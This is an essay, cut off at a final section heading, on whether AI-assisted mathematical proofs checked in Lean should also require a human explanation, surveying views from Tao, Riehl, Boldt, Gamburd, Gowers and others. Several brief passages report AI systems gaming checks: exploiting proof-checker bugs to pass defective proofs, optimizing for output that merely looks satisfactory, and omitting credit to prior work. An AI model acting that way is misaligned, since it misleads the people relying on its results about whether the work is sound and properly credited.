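# Requiring a human-understandable explanation for AI-assisted proofs

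## Proving, checking and understanding a theorem

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved. A proof is an argument that starts from accepted assumptions and reaches the statement through steps that each follow logically from earlier ones. Until recently, people found nearly all proofs and wrote them down for other people to read. AI systems now prove theorems too, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and software can certify these proofs even when no person has followed the argument. Many mathematicians want to accept AI-assisted results only if they come with a human-understandable argument, a proposal called the explanation requirement. Some critics find it too strict and others find it too weak. Their disagreement is easier to understand after separating a few things that proofs used to provide together.

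### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Take a very short theorem: the sum of two even numbers is even. A whole number is even if it is twice some whole number. A textbook proof might run like this:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m. So a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is twice a whole number. Hence a + b is even.

This proof skips the rule of algebra that turns 2k + 2m into 2(k + m), because any reader can fill it in. Research papers skip far more. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), the art scholar Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao point out that papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that referees do not always check them line by line. Experienced readers rely instead on what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of an argument, an early impression of whether it is likely to be correct.

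A formal proof leaves no such gaps. Its author writes it in a computer language so strict that a program can check every step mechanically. The program is a proof assistant, and the one that matters most in this debate is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2014. Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that people have already put into Lean. The theorem about even numbers looks like this:

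```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℤ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  use k + m
  rw [hk, hm, mul_add]
```

The first three lines state the theorem. The symbol ℤ stands for the whole numbers, positive, negative and zero, and ∃ means "there exists". The theorem is that, for whole numbers a and b, if a = 2k for some k and b = 2m for some m, then a + b = 2n for some n. The rest is the proof. The two "obtain" lines name k and m, the "use" line supplies k + m as the number n, and the last line does the algebra, citing by name the rule that the textbook proof left out.

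A person can read these seven lines with a little help, and they follow the prose closely, but not all formal proofs are like this. A tutorial from the Berlin research institute ZIB (2024) works through the same theorem, then uses Lean to search for a shorter proof. The search finds a one-line proof that uses a more general fact already in Mathlib (a sum is even exactly when both numbers are even or neither is). This proof is valid, but a reader who did not already know why the theorem holds would learn almost nothing from it.

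According to Lean's reference manual, when Lean accepts a proof, the kernel, the core program that does the checking, has accepted a proof of the formal statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms that the code relies on. Users can also ask for a list of those axioms, which exposes any step that someone left as a placeholder. The manual separates this from the question of what the statement means, which the kernel does not check. If the person typing the code above had mistakenly put 3 wherever it has 2, Lean would still accept the proof, and the theorem would still be named "even_add_even" even though it was about multiples of 3. Klowden and Tao give a more serious example, in which a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem lets the unknowns be zero, so an AI system can produce a certified proof that the theorem is false. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions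 it uses. Anyone who relies on the check also trusts that Lean's logic is sound and that its programmers implemented it correctly.

Formal proofs used to be rare because they were so laborious. Klowden and Tao estimated in March 2026 that writing one took five to ten times as much work as writing the ordinary proof. Autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a formal proof by an AI system, changed this. It worked badly at first. Meta's attempt in May 2026 to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. In September Anthropic used a swarm of AI agents to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and produced some 13 million lines of code. By November the company had cut the time to 30 hours. Checked proofs, meaning formal proofs that a proof assistant has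 accepted, are becoming easier to produce. But autoformalization starts from an argument that a person or an AI has already written out. Turning millions of lines of code back into an argument that a person can follow is a separate task.

### Three states that can come apart

A person can know that a theorem is true without having seen a proof, by trusting the people who checked it. Most people who use Pythagoras's theorem do this, and so do most mathematicians when they cite a result from a distant field. A person or a program can check a proof by verifying that each step is valid. Understanding is harder to define. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) describes it as a grasp of how a body of ideas fits together, clear enough that one can ask meaningful questions about those ideas.

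The even-number theorem shows the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. Someone who has only checked the proof can say that every line is correct, while someone who understands it can see that the argument doesn't depend on any special property of 2, so the sum of two multiples of 3 must be a multiple of 3, and the same holds for 17. They can also explain why the argument fails for odd numbers, where the two leftover 1s add up to another 2. Lean's verdict doesn't include this information, which mathematicians need to use the idea elsewhere.

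For larger theorems, proving, checking and understanding can happen separately. The classification of finite simple groups, a kind of complete catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, spans tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that no human had fully understood the proof. Mathematicians still relied on the theorem before anyone had a complete mechanical check. When the startup Axiom Math formalized it in November 2026, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. A reader can also understand a proof before it has been fully checked. Klowden and Tao observe that a single misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but that a reader who sees a clear strategy in the proof can often repair the damage.

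AI has made the remaining combination, checked but not understood, far more common. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifying the proof on four points: Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, it proves exactly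 that statement, and several independent checking programs accept the underlying proof.

Hadari and Koberda answer that mathematicians could at that moment give a public account of their grounds for accepting the theorem, but still had to explain why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else they might lead. The work of Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, shows this gap. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the check is complete, with all 175,187 files compiling and a second, independently written kernel finding no errors. The readable guide that Rubinstein posted alongside it, a 265-page working draft dated November 22, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright.

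### What publication used to establish

Before AI, an article with a new proof announced the result, named the contributors, and gave decent evidence that they understood the proof, since there were few ways to obtain one without understanding it. Hadari and Koberda describe the traditional paper as documentation of an intellectual act by its author. They credit the mathematician Daniel Litt with a related observation, that institutions have used mathematical text as a signal of both progress in the subject and the writer's expertise, and now have to treat the two separately.

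Hadari and Koberda concede that writing a proof never guaranteed understanding it, since a person could always fill a paper with careful mechanical manipulation and little insight, and that a person today can study an AI-generated proof until they know it thoroughly. Still, it was reasonable to presume that people understood the proofs they wrote, and institutions relied on that presumption. A participant in a November 2025 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) said that people usually gain understanding by working out a proof themselves, and that this mechanism is missing when a machine supplies the proof.

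In September 2026, a journal asked one of the two authors, Hadari or Koberda, for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. The reader came to suspect that AI had generated the whole text. A note at the end disclosed AI help, but it was too vague to show whether the named author had supplied the idea, read every line, or done much less. The paper still announced its theorem as effectively as any other would, but the reader couldn't tell who had done what or whether the named author could have explained it.

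Correctness was also a smaller part of publishing than outsiders tend to assume. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) argues that most papers do not settle a question that everyone already wanted settled. Their authors have to persuade colleagues that their problem and approach are worthwhile, and they explain their reasoning so that others can strengthen the weak steps and reuse the strong ones. Lehalle, an applied mathematician, recalls that the referees of one such paper asked whether its theory and application belonged together but did not question its proofs.

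Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, treats proving, checking and understanding a theorem as a pipeline. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone communicates it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it by absorbing it, simplifying it and using its ideas in their own work, and finally the best version enters the textbooks. In Tao's view, only generating proofs was ever an explicit goal. The other stages followed because the people who could generate proofs generally went on to do the rest or make it possible. If AI speeds up the early stages and leaves the later ones at human pace, proofs pile up in between.

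### What people can contribute

Once a machine can supply the proof, it is no longer simple to say who did the work. People can contribute in several ways, and recent work offers an example of each. Examples without another source come from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

- Choosing the problem: Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, picked an open question about an optimization method from 1983, knowing about ten people who would be glad of an answer.
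- Steering the search: ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs, and Ryu kept the correct fragments and fed them back in with a new prompt.
- Finding the argument: Ravi Vakil and two colleagues saw, in an AI system's proof of a simple case, how the general proof ought to go, and sketched it for the system to fill in.
- Checking it: dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code for themselves, as the Lean and Mathlib communities report.
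- Explaining it: a group including Jordan Ellenberg and Geordie Williamson studied a program that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system had written, and worked out that it was building high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked for.
- Relating it to earlier work: Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results on which the Riemann hypothesis proof draws.

Proving, checking and understanding a theorem need not be done by the same person, or by a person at all. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write the guide. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted research in information theory, notes that a single paper may combine parts that people developed with parts that AI developed, and recommends describing them separately.

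The explanation requirement makes acceptance depend on one item from this list. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, contains a mild official version. Among the standards that mathematical organizations might adopt, it suggests "requiring human descriptions of central arguments obtained by automated tools". It doesn't specify who should be able to follow the description, or whether its author must be able to answer questions about it.

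Such a rule could already apply to many results. By late 2026 AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a wider family of functions, and had settled the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem about the equations of fluid flow. They had also found a new lower bound in the unit-distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. Some of these systems worked almost alone and others under close human guidance. The startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. In October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems. Autoformalization had also produced checked proofs of older theorems, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Weil conjectures.

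## The case for requiring a human explanation

Supporters of the explanation requirement agree that a checked proof should not be enough for acceptance, but they disagree about what should come with it. Some would accept any readable text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Others want a person to write the text, or want an author who can answer questions about the proof. Still others want the mathematical community as a whole to withhold acceptance until somebody can explain the result. These versions need separate names because an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

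### What supporters ask for

Any intelligible write-up satisfies the text version of the requirement, even if an AI system wrote it. In a 2025 talk, *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, proposed this version and added a computer-checked proof as a defense against AI arguments that look convincing and are wrong. Riehl wrote on the last slide that "any artificially generated mathematical text will not be considered as a proof unless" it is presented as "a natural language text paired with a computer formalization" of every definition, theorem and proof. The proof assistant must accept the formalization, and "human expert referees" must have "vetted both the formalization and the paired text". Nobody has to write the text personally or defend it in front of an audience.

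The mathematician Kevin Buzzard opened a *Discussion* (2025) on the Lean community's forum about the slide. One participant asked whether the text could resemble the comments in a computer program. Buzzard's impression was that it had to look like a mathematics paper. Riehl called the norm provocative and preliminary, but was "happy to defend" it.

Axel Boldt (2026), of Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, argues in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that results from large language models "should be accompanied by human-written explanations". If an AI write-up spends pages on routine steps and hurries past the new idea, Boldt wants the human author to shorten the routine steps and explain the new idea at length. The author should also replace long calculations with a concept or a figure where possible, and say why the result matters and where research might go next. Boldt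 thinks the community should require all this, but so far it is one mathematician's proposal.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which more than 4,000 people have signed, is far more cautious. It suggests "human descriptions of central arguments", which most naturally means descriptions that people write, limited to the main ideas of a proof. The phrase could also mean descriptions for people to read, which an AI system could supply. The suggestion appears in advice to mathematical organizations and funders, as one of several things that their policies "might include", alongside formal verification and outside review before submission. An organization could follow the declaration in good faith without ever asking for a human description. The working group is firmer with individual mathematicians, but on a different matter. It says that responsibility for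 correctness and for citations "remains exclusively with the human authors".

The person version requires a named author to be able to explain the proof and answer questions about it, even if the text is good. Pavel Etingof (2026), in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, tells students and other beginners that they must be able to "explain everything in your write-up on the spot". Etingof, who teaches at MIT, also asks for the human-written version, saying that students should check AI output in full detail and then rewrite it in their own way. This is strictly worded advice in a guide that he expects to go out of date quickly. He mentions a penalty only for coursework, since most universities treat handing in an AI solution that one cannot explain as a breach of academic integrity.

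Tao applies the same idea to research papers. He says authors should not publish a result unless they can "convincingly demonstrate that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk" on it, and the talk must be correct and give proper credit. Tao calls this a rule of thumb, but he goes further and regards a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. Authors can fail the first test even when their proof passes the second. Suppose a company posts a checked proof that none of its staff understands, and a mathematician elsewhere works out how to explain it. The company's staff still fail the talk rule, but someone can now explain the proof.

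In the waiting version, the mathematical community withholds acceptance of a proof until somebody, not necessarily an author, can explain it. Alexander Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, ends *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) by asking whether mathematicians can agree to accept a result as mathematics only once somebody understands it and "can show the next person why". This is the broadest of the proposals, since it governs what counts as mathematics, but it is also the least binding because Gamburd poses it to his colleagues as an open question.

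### Understanding as the goal

The main argument for all four versions is that mathematicians prove theorems in order to understand mathematics. The classic statement of this argument is the geometer William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, which Tao considers just as relevant now. Thurston thought that asking how mathematicians prove theorems assumed too much, so he preferred to ask how they "advance human understanding of mathematics".

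Thurston proposed to measure progress in mathematics by whether people come to think more clearly and effectively about it. He was criticizing a popular picture in which mathematicians begin with definitions and axioms, pose questions, and look for a chain of deductions that settles them. This picture leaves out where the questions come from, and it suggests that one could measure progress by counting theorems. He remarked that someone who prints out the first 10,000 prime numbers may find that the list isn't what they wanted.

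Thurston's larger example was the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and mathematicians argued about the proof for years. Thurston thought that people knew the theorem was true and argued mainly because they still wanted to understand why.

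The most useful evidence in the essay comes from Thurston's own career. As a young mathematician he worked on foliations, ways of splitting a space into layers like the pages of a book. He quickly proved a series of striking theorems and published the most important in the formidable style usual in journals. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising one another to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed interesting questions remained. But his papers assumed a background that few readers shared, so newcomers found the subject very hard to enter, and people already in it saw little credit left to earn.

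When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he worked differently. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, lectured on the ideas behind his proofs, and was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove. The subject flourished. He concluded that other mathematicians had needed his way of thinking more than his proof of any particular theorem.

The foliations episode is a reason to worry about the speed of new results as much as about machines. Thurston's theorems were correct and important, a person had written them up, and he could presumably have explained any of them on request. They would have met the text, human-written and person versions of the requirement, but mathematicians still left the field. Many AI proofs arriving quickly could have the same effect on a larger scale. If so, an author's explanation would help only where other people had the time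 and motive to take it in.

Two episodes from one career are thin evidence for a general rule, and Thurston was not a neutral witness. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote his essay often forget its context. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of speculative mathematics, and he was defending it. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn called him a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. In *As Thurston Says* (2020), Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor contrasted his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose work with computers gives a very different picture of mathematics.

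Thurston also acknowledged that people sometimes want a validated result just to quote and rely on. They had done so with one of his own theorems about three-dimensional spaces, partly because they trusted him and the experts who had discussed the proof with him. His essay makes a good case that mathematicians value understanding most, but a further argument is needed to show that they should refuse to accept a theorem until they understand it.

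### Solved problems as a proxy

Thurston could treat counting theorems as merely a bad habit because the people who proved theorems usually understood them. AI has made the habit more harmful. On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for reaching conceptual understanding.

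Solving a famous open problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding. People nearly always had to find a new idea to do it, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea until it could go into a textbook. If a company treats the problem as a benchmark for its models, and announces the answer before anyone has isolated the new methods or written them up properly, mathematicians get a solution without the understanding that used to come with it.

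In his essay on the goals of mathematics, Tao draws on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Mathematicians have many goals, such as building theories, training students and producing knowledge that others can use. Progress on one goal used to bring progress on the others, so a prize committee could reward solved problems and promote the other goals with little extra effort.

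Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to make these goals diverge. Generative models optimize for output that looks satisfactory, which makes them unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it measures. AI companies also stand to make money from the achievements that are easiest to quote. Proof assistants address part of the first problem because they reject proofs that are merely plausible, but a proof that passes may still be one that nobody understands.

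Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports that the declaration gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week, though Timothy Gowers explained his refusal to sign in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). Not all the signatories were long-standing opponents of AI. Joseph Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reported that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier. Tao and the other signatories supplied a premise that supporters of the explanation requirement need, but they proposed no rule about publication.

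In a reply published by Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. He added that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that interpreting an AI proof may take many mathematicians, as it has with very long human proofs. This is a reason not to panic about unexplained proofs, but it doesn't justify treating them as explained. A supporter of the waiting version could agree with most of his argument.

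### From a proof to a textbook

Tao uses Goodhart's law to work out a better target. He starts with the crudest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and adds a stage whenever he sees how people could meet the goal and still get a bad result.

Rewarding people just for generating proofs would bring in many wrong ones. Tao notes that any mathematician with a public email address already receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So somebody must also verify the proofs. Proof assistants are a real advance here, because readers no longer have to rely on an author's reputation or diligence to trust that a checked proof is correct. But a community that rewards verified solutions can still accumulate proofs that nobody understands. In August 2026, a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Tao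 thought many of them were probably correct, but a substantial number had no expert offering to vouch for them, and some submitters had said they were not qualified to do so themselves.

The next stage is to communicate the proof. Tao finds that AI write-ups have nearly flawless grammar and formatting but explain the argument poorly. They often dwell on trivial steps, pass quickly over the new ones, and omit the overview that would let a reader decide whether to continue. Boldt suggests this is because routine steps recur in a model's training data and new ideas do not.

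Tao expects AI systems to get much better at this, although he also sees a danger in prose that is too smooth. Any argument for the human-written version that relies on AI prose being poor may therefore not hold for long. Boldt makes a similar concession by claiming only that, at the current stage of AI development, human experts are better at explaining a result's significance.

Other mathematicians still have to digest a clear proof, and its authors can help by describing their insights and false starts. Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that mathematicians used to let outcomes speak for themselves, and that "this worked until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process" (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*). Authors and their tools cannot complete this digestion alone, because it depends on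 what other people find worth using.

Finally, mathematicians make the result canonical by restating it in its natural generality, replacing the first proof with the right one, connecting it to related results and teaching it to students. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. Engineers and physicists learn mathematics from textbooks rather than the latest journals, and much of the success of AI systems comes from the same textbooks.

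On this account, a checked proof without an explanation has completed only two of five stages, which is a good reason to call it unfinished. Whether its authors may publish it anyway is a separate question, since unfinished work can be useful and somebody else might finish it. To derive the talk rule from the pipeline, Tao must also assume that because proofs are becoming plentiful while expert attention stays scarce, people who contribute a proof should also do the work of making it usable.

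In a remark included in Etingof's guide, Paul Seidel says that a solved problem has always meant one that the community understands, or at least has an accessible path toward understanding. He compares an AI-generated proof to a revelation "from an alien civilization". In his view, posting such a proof online does not make it common knowledge, and whoever publishes it takes on the job of making it so by writing to people, discussing it in person and giving talks.

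This duty is easier to accept for a company that has spent heavily on a proof and wants credit for it than for an amateur who obtains a correct proof and can't explain it. The talk rule would keep the amateur's proof from being published without bringing anyone closer to an explanation.

### Responsibility for errors and credit

Some supporters argue more narrowly that people who sign a paper take responsibility for its mistakes and for crediting those whose ideas they use. This argument does not depend on what mathematics is for.

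Boldt argues that language models produce text that resembles a proof but commonly contains subtle errors, so an author who accepts full responsibility for it needs "a complete understanding of all arguments". Etingof gives students the same reason, using the hypothetical example of an AI argument with a hidden assumption that all odd numbers are prime. An author who could not have spotted that assumption can give readers very little assurance that the proof is correct.

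This works well for prose proofs but less well for machine-checked ones. Lean would reject a step that relied on all odd numbers being prime, whether or not the author had noticed it. People still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, but they can do that without following the proof.

Boldt asks for an explanation as well as a formal proof, and argues against relying completely on the formal proof because its formal statement may not match the informal one, and because AI systems have found bugs in proof checkers that let them pass off defective proofs as correct. An author who understands the argument has some protection against both dangers. But the Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with both dangers differently when they certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

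Mathematicians also do not usually expect complete understanding from one another. Thurston recalled learning as a graduate student that authors may cite a theorem without having read the full proof. When he doubted a result, he could ask people in the field, and they would explain it or send him to somebody who could.

The need to credit earlier work is a stronger reason to require an explanation, because no proof assistant checks where an idea came from. AI systems often fail to cite work that they draw on. Etingof warns that a student who pastes in such output may commit plagiarism without knowing it, and the Fields Medalists raised the same concern about solutions that companies rush to announce.

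Gamburd documents a dispute of this kind over the Navier–Stokes proof. The European Mathematical Society noted that OpenAI's solution followed a strategy closely related to one from Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge, believed that OpenAI's system had followed this line of work, while Alpöge saw a closer resemblance to a different proof. Compiling the code can't settle such a question, because someone has to identify the proof's main ideas and find them in earlier papers. That is a large part of explaining a proof, but it doesn't require following every step, so this argument supports the Leiden Declaration's standard of describing the central arguments better than Boldt's standard of complete understanding.

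### Demonstrating and certifying

Gamburd would object to unexplained proofs even if they contained no errors and credited everyone. He wrote his essay in the days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. OpenAI had released 166 pages of prose and 616,000 lines of Lean after 88 hours of work by some 10,000 AI agents. As far as Gamburd could tell, no one had yet publicly claimed to have read all of the prose.

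Gamburd distinguishes between demonstrating a theorem and certifying it, both of which are called "proof". Demonstrating a theorem means showing somebody why it is true, so it requires a person to understand. Certifying a theorem means making it certain, which can be done without showing anything to anyone. Gamburd illustrates demonstration with a story about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who opened a copy of Euclid at the age of forty, read Pythagoras's theorem and declared it impossible. Hobbes then worked back through the earlier propositions until he was convinced. Checking the theorem in Lean would have made him certain of it without showing him why it is true.

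People can check some proofs without being able to follow them, even when the proofs are short. Gamburd borrows the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh's example of a thirty-line computer proof in the algebra of symmetry. Readers cannot follow any two consecutive lines of it.

Gamburd accepts the computer-assisted proofs of the four-color theorem and of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, because people had devised the strategies and could explain them to one another. He worries about theorems that are certifiably true but that people accept on the authority of whoever or whatever certified them, without being able to comprehend them. He calls these theorems "revealed", after the medieval articles of faith. He expects AI systems to produce many of them, because developers train the systems to satisfy a proof checker and do not reward readability. For Gamburd, the turning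 point comes when mathematicians accept a revealed theorem by publishing it, awarding it a prize or building on it.

Mathematicians already accept results every day that they have not checked. Gamburd replies that this is like accepting a promissory note. The demonstration exists, and anyone with the training can ask to see it, whereas nobody can redeem a proof that is too long or too strange for any person to follow. This is a good reply, but it narrows his claim to proofs that nobody can follow. He grants that people can presumably read the 166 pages on Navier–Stokes, so that proof was a note that nobody had yet redeemed. Alpöge's far longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appeared two months later, is a better candidate for a revealed theorem, but it is too early to tell whether the argument is beyond human understanding or people just need more time.

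The comparison with faith is also misleading in one respect. Gamburd places the authority partly in the corporation that owns the AI system, but dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code for themselves, a kind of check that medieval believers could not make on a revelation. They had to trust the checking software, which others can inspect, but they did not have to take a company's word. They still did not understand why the theorem is true, which is enough to support Gamburd's main point.

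Gamburd also has a practical reason for waiting. An AI company can prove a famous theorem, but it needs journals, prize committees and working mathematicians to recognize the result. Because rival companies compete for this recognition, Gamburd regards withholding it as the one sanction that mathematicians control. He would have them cooperate with companies that respect their practices and refuse to cooperate with the others. The plan depends on companies continuing to want approval and on mathematicians acting together. Another drawback is that mathematicians would be declining to build on theorems they have excellent reason to believe.

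### Is the requirement unfair to people who use AI?

Mathematicians who work with pencil and paper can publish a theorem without supplying a formal proof or showing that they could lecture on it. Boldt expects people who report AI results to complain that it is unfair to demand these things only of them. He replies that they have put in much less work than their colleagues, so it is fair to hold them to a higher burden of proof. He adds that the demands protect referees from a flood of quickly produced, low-quality papers and follow from the goal of maximizing human understanding.

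The point about work is the weakest part of this reply. Journals do not ask someone who finds a lucky half-page proof to make up the missing hours, and some AI-assisted results take a lot of work, as Buckmaster and Alpöge's year on the fluid equations shows. Effort is also poor evidence that a proof is right. The flood of papers is a better reason, because referees have limited time, but it supports a filter for papers that arrive in bulk much more than for a single careful one. The appeal to understanding is sound, but it implies that people who never use AI should have to explain their proofs too.

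Riehl gave a better defense in the forum discussion that Buzzard had started. She wrote that she had deliberately set a higher standard for AI proofs because there is more evidence for a human proof than appears in the paper. The author can often supply a missing step, and the theorem is often true even if the written proof contains a mistake. Tao added that some of what people learn while searching for a proof shows in the order of the argument or the choice of notation. If Riehl and Tao are right, AI users carry no extra burden, because they have to provide deliberately what other authors provide as a by-product of finding the proof.

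A special rule for AI would still be hard to apply. Timothy Chow, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that there is no clear line between human-generated and AI-generated proofs. He had served on a committee that gave a prize to a proof that relied on a notebook in Mathematica, a commercial program for algebra and calculation, and he wondered how to classify it. Chow also predicted that people would hide their use of AI if admitting it meant months of extra work. Jason Rute had already met a doctoral student who got a key idea from a language model and kept quiet about it. Chow was thinking of the work of writing formal proofs, which AI has since greatly reduced, but authors have the same incentive to hide AI use if the extra work is writing an explanation.

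Tao's talk rule avoids most of these problems because it applies to whoever signs the paper and its wording does not mention AI. Someone who found a proof by hand can usually pass with little effort, and someone who got it from a machine can pass by studying it. Boldt's reply does not justify special burdens for AI users, but supporters of the requirement do not need it to. If all authors had to be able to explain their proofs, editors could reject unexplained AI results without first establishing who or what had found them.

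## The case for accepting a checked proof that nobody can explain

Mathematicians who object to the explanation requirement usually agree that understanding matters, but they argue that a theorem can be worth having before anyone understands it. They add that their colleagues have relied for decades on a proof too large for one person to master. On this view, once a proof assistant has accepted a proof and people have confirmed what the formal statement means, there is little reason to wait for an explanation before using the theorem.

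### Truth before understanding

Timothy Nguyen defends this view most directly in his reply to the Fields Medalists, which Proofs and Prompts published. He argues that mathematicians' ideas of proof and understanding changed as they moved from geometric construction to symbolic calculation, and later to numerical algorithms and computers. He expects AI systems to continue this pattern. If he is right, requiring the kind of explanation mathematicians give today may fix in place a standard that has kept changing.

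Nguyen also points out that mathematicians already routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so their expertise is "selective." He concludes that building on formally verified machine proofs expands the mathematical toolkit. He sees a possible benefit in proofs that take many people to interpret, because mathematicians then have to ask what is worth understanding.

Nguyen's boldest claim is that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury". People want to know facts about nature even when nobody fully understands the things involved. He thinks Platonists, who hold that mathematical truths exist independently of human minds, should welcome a machine that can find and confirm useful ones. He compares famous open problems to finding longitude at sea, which once attracted enormous intellectual effort and large rewards. Anyone with a GPS receiver can now do it without expertise, and nobody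 regrets losing the old skill.

The GPS comparison works better for people who use mathematics than for people who develop it. Drivers don't need to understand GPS because engineers do, and the engineers can repair or extend it. There may be nobody who understands an unexplained proof well enough to do the same. The point about selective expertise has a similar gap, since a mathematician who cites a theorem without understanding its proof normally assumes that somebody else understands it. The history shows only that standards change, and some changes may be for the worse.

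Despite these objections, a checked proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem holds. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture and then led its formal verification, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he most values the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". He doesn't say that unexplained proofs are good enough, but someone with his priorities has much less reason to reject them than someone with Thurston's.

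### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

The Fields Medalists' declaration called solving problems a tool and proxy for conceptual understanding. Gowers, himself a Fields Medalist, agreed with much of the declaration but thought that this ranking left out many mathematicians. He describes a spectrum from people who mainly want to solve problems, and regard conceptual understanding as a very important means of doing so, to people who mainly want to understand, often called theory-builders, who regard solving problems as a very important means to that. Gowers thinks it has been good for the subject to have people all along the spectrum, and he did not want to suggest to a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

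If solving problems is a legitimate goal of mathematics alongside understanding, then an unexplained proof has achieved something that matters for its own sake, even though it leaves other work undone. Gowers therefore weakens the main argument for the explanation requirement, which treats understanding as the only final goal. He doesn't propose accepting unexplained proofs, though, and he says he is not joining an opposing camp. He agrees that mathematicians face a crisis but analyzes it slightly differently.

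Gowers opens his post with a story that favors the other side. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by studying the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This got him no closer to Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials much better when he studied them later. Gowers tells the story to support the declaration's point that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. Even a committed problem-solver could miss out on that learning if a machine supplied the answer.

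M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's in Proofs and Prompts, accepts that mathematics is about understanding but doubts that mathematicians have acted on it. Departments count papers and citations, journals compete for results, and hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. Doğan thinks it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This is a fair criticism of the institutions and also a reason to reform them, which supporters of the requirement could say they are trying to do.

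### A theorem that nobody had mastered whole

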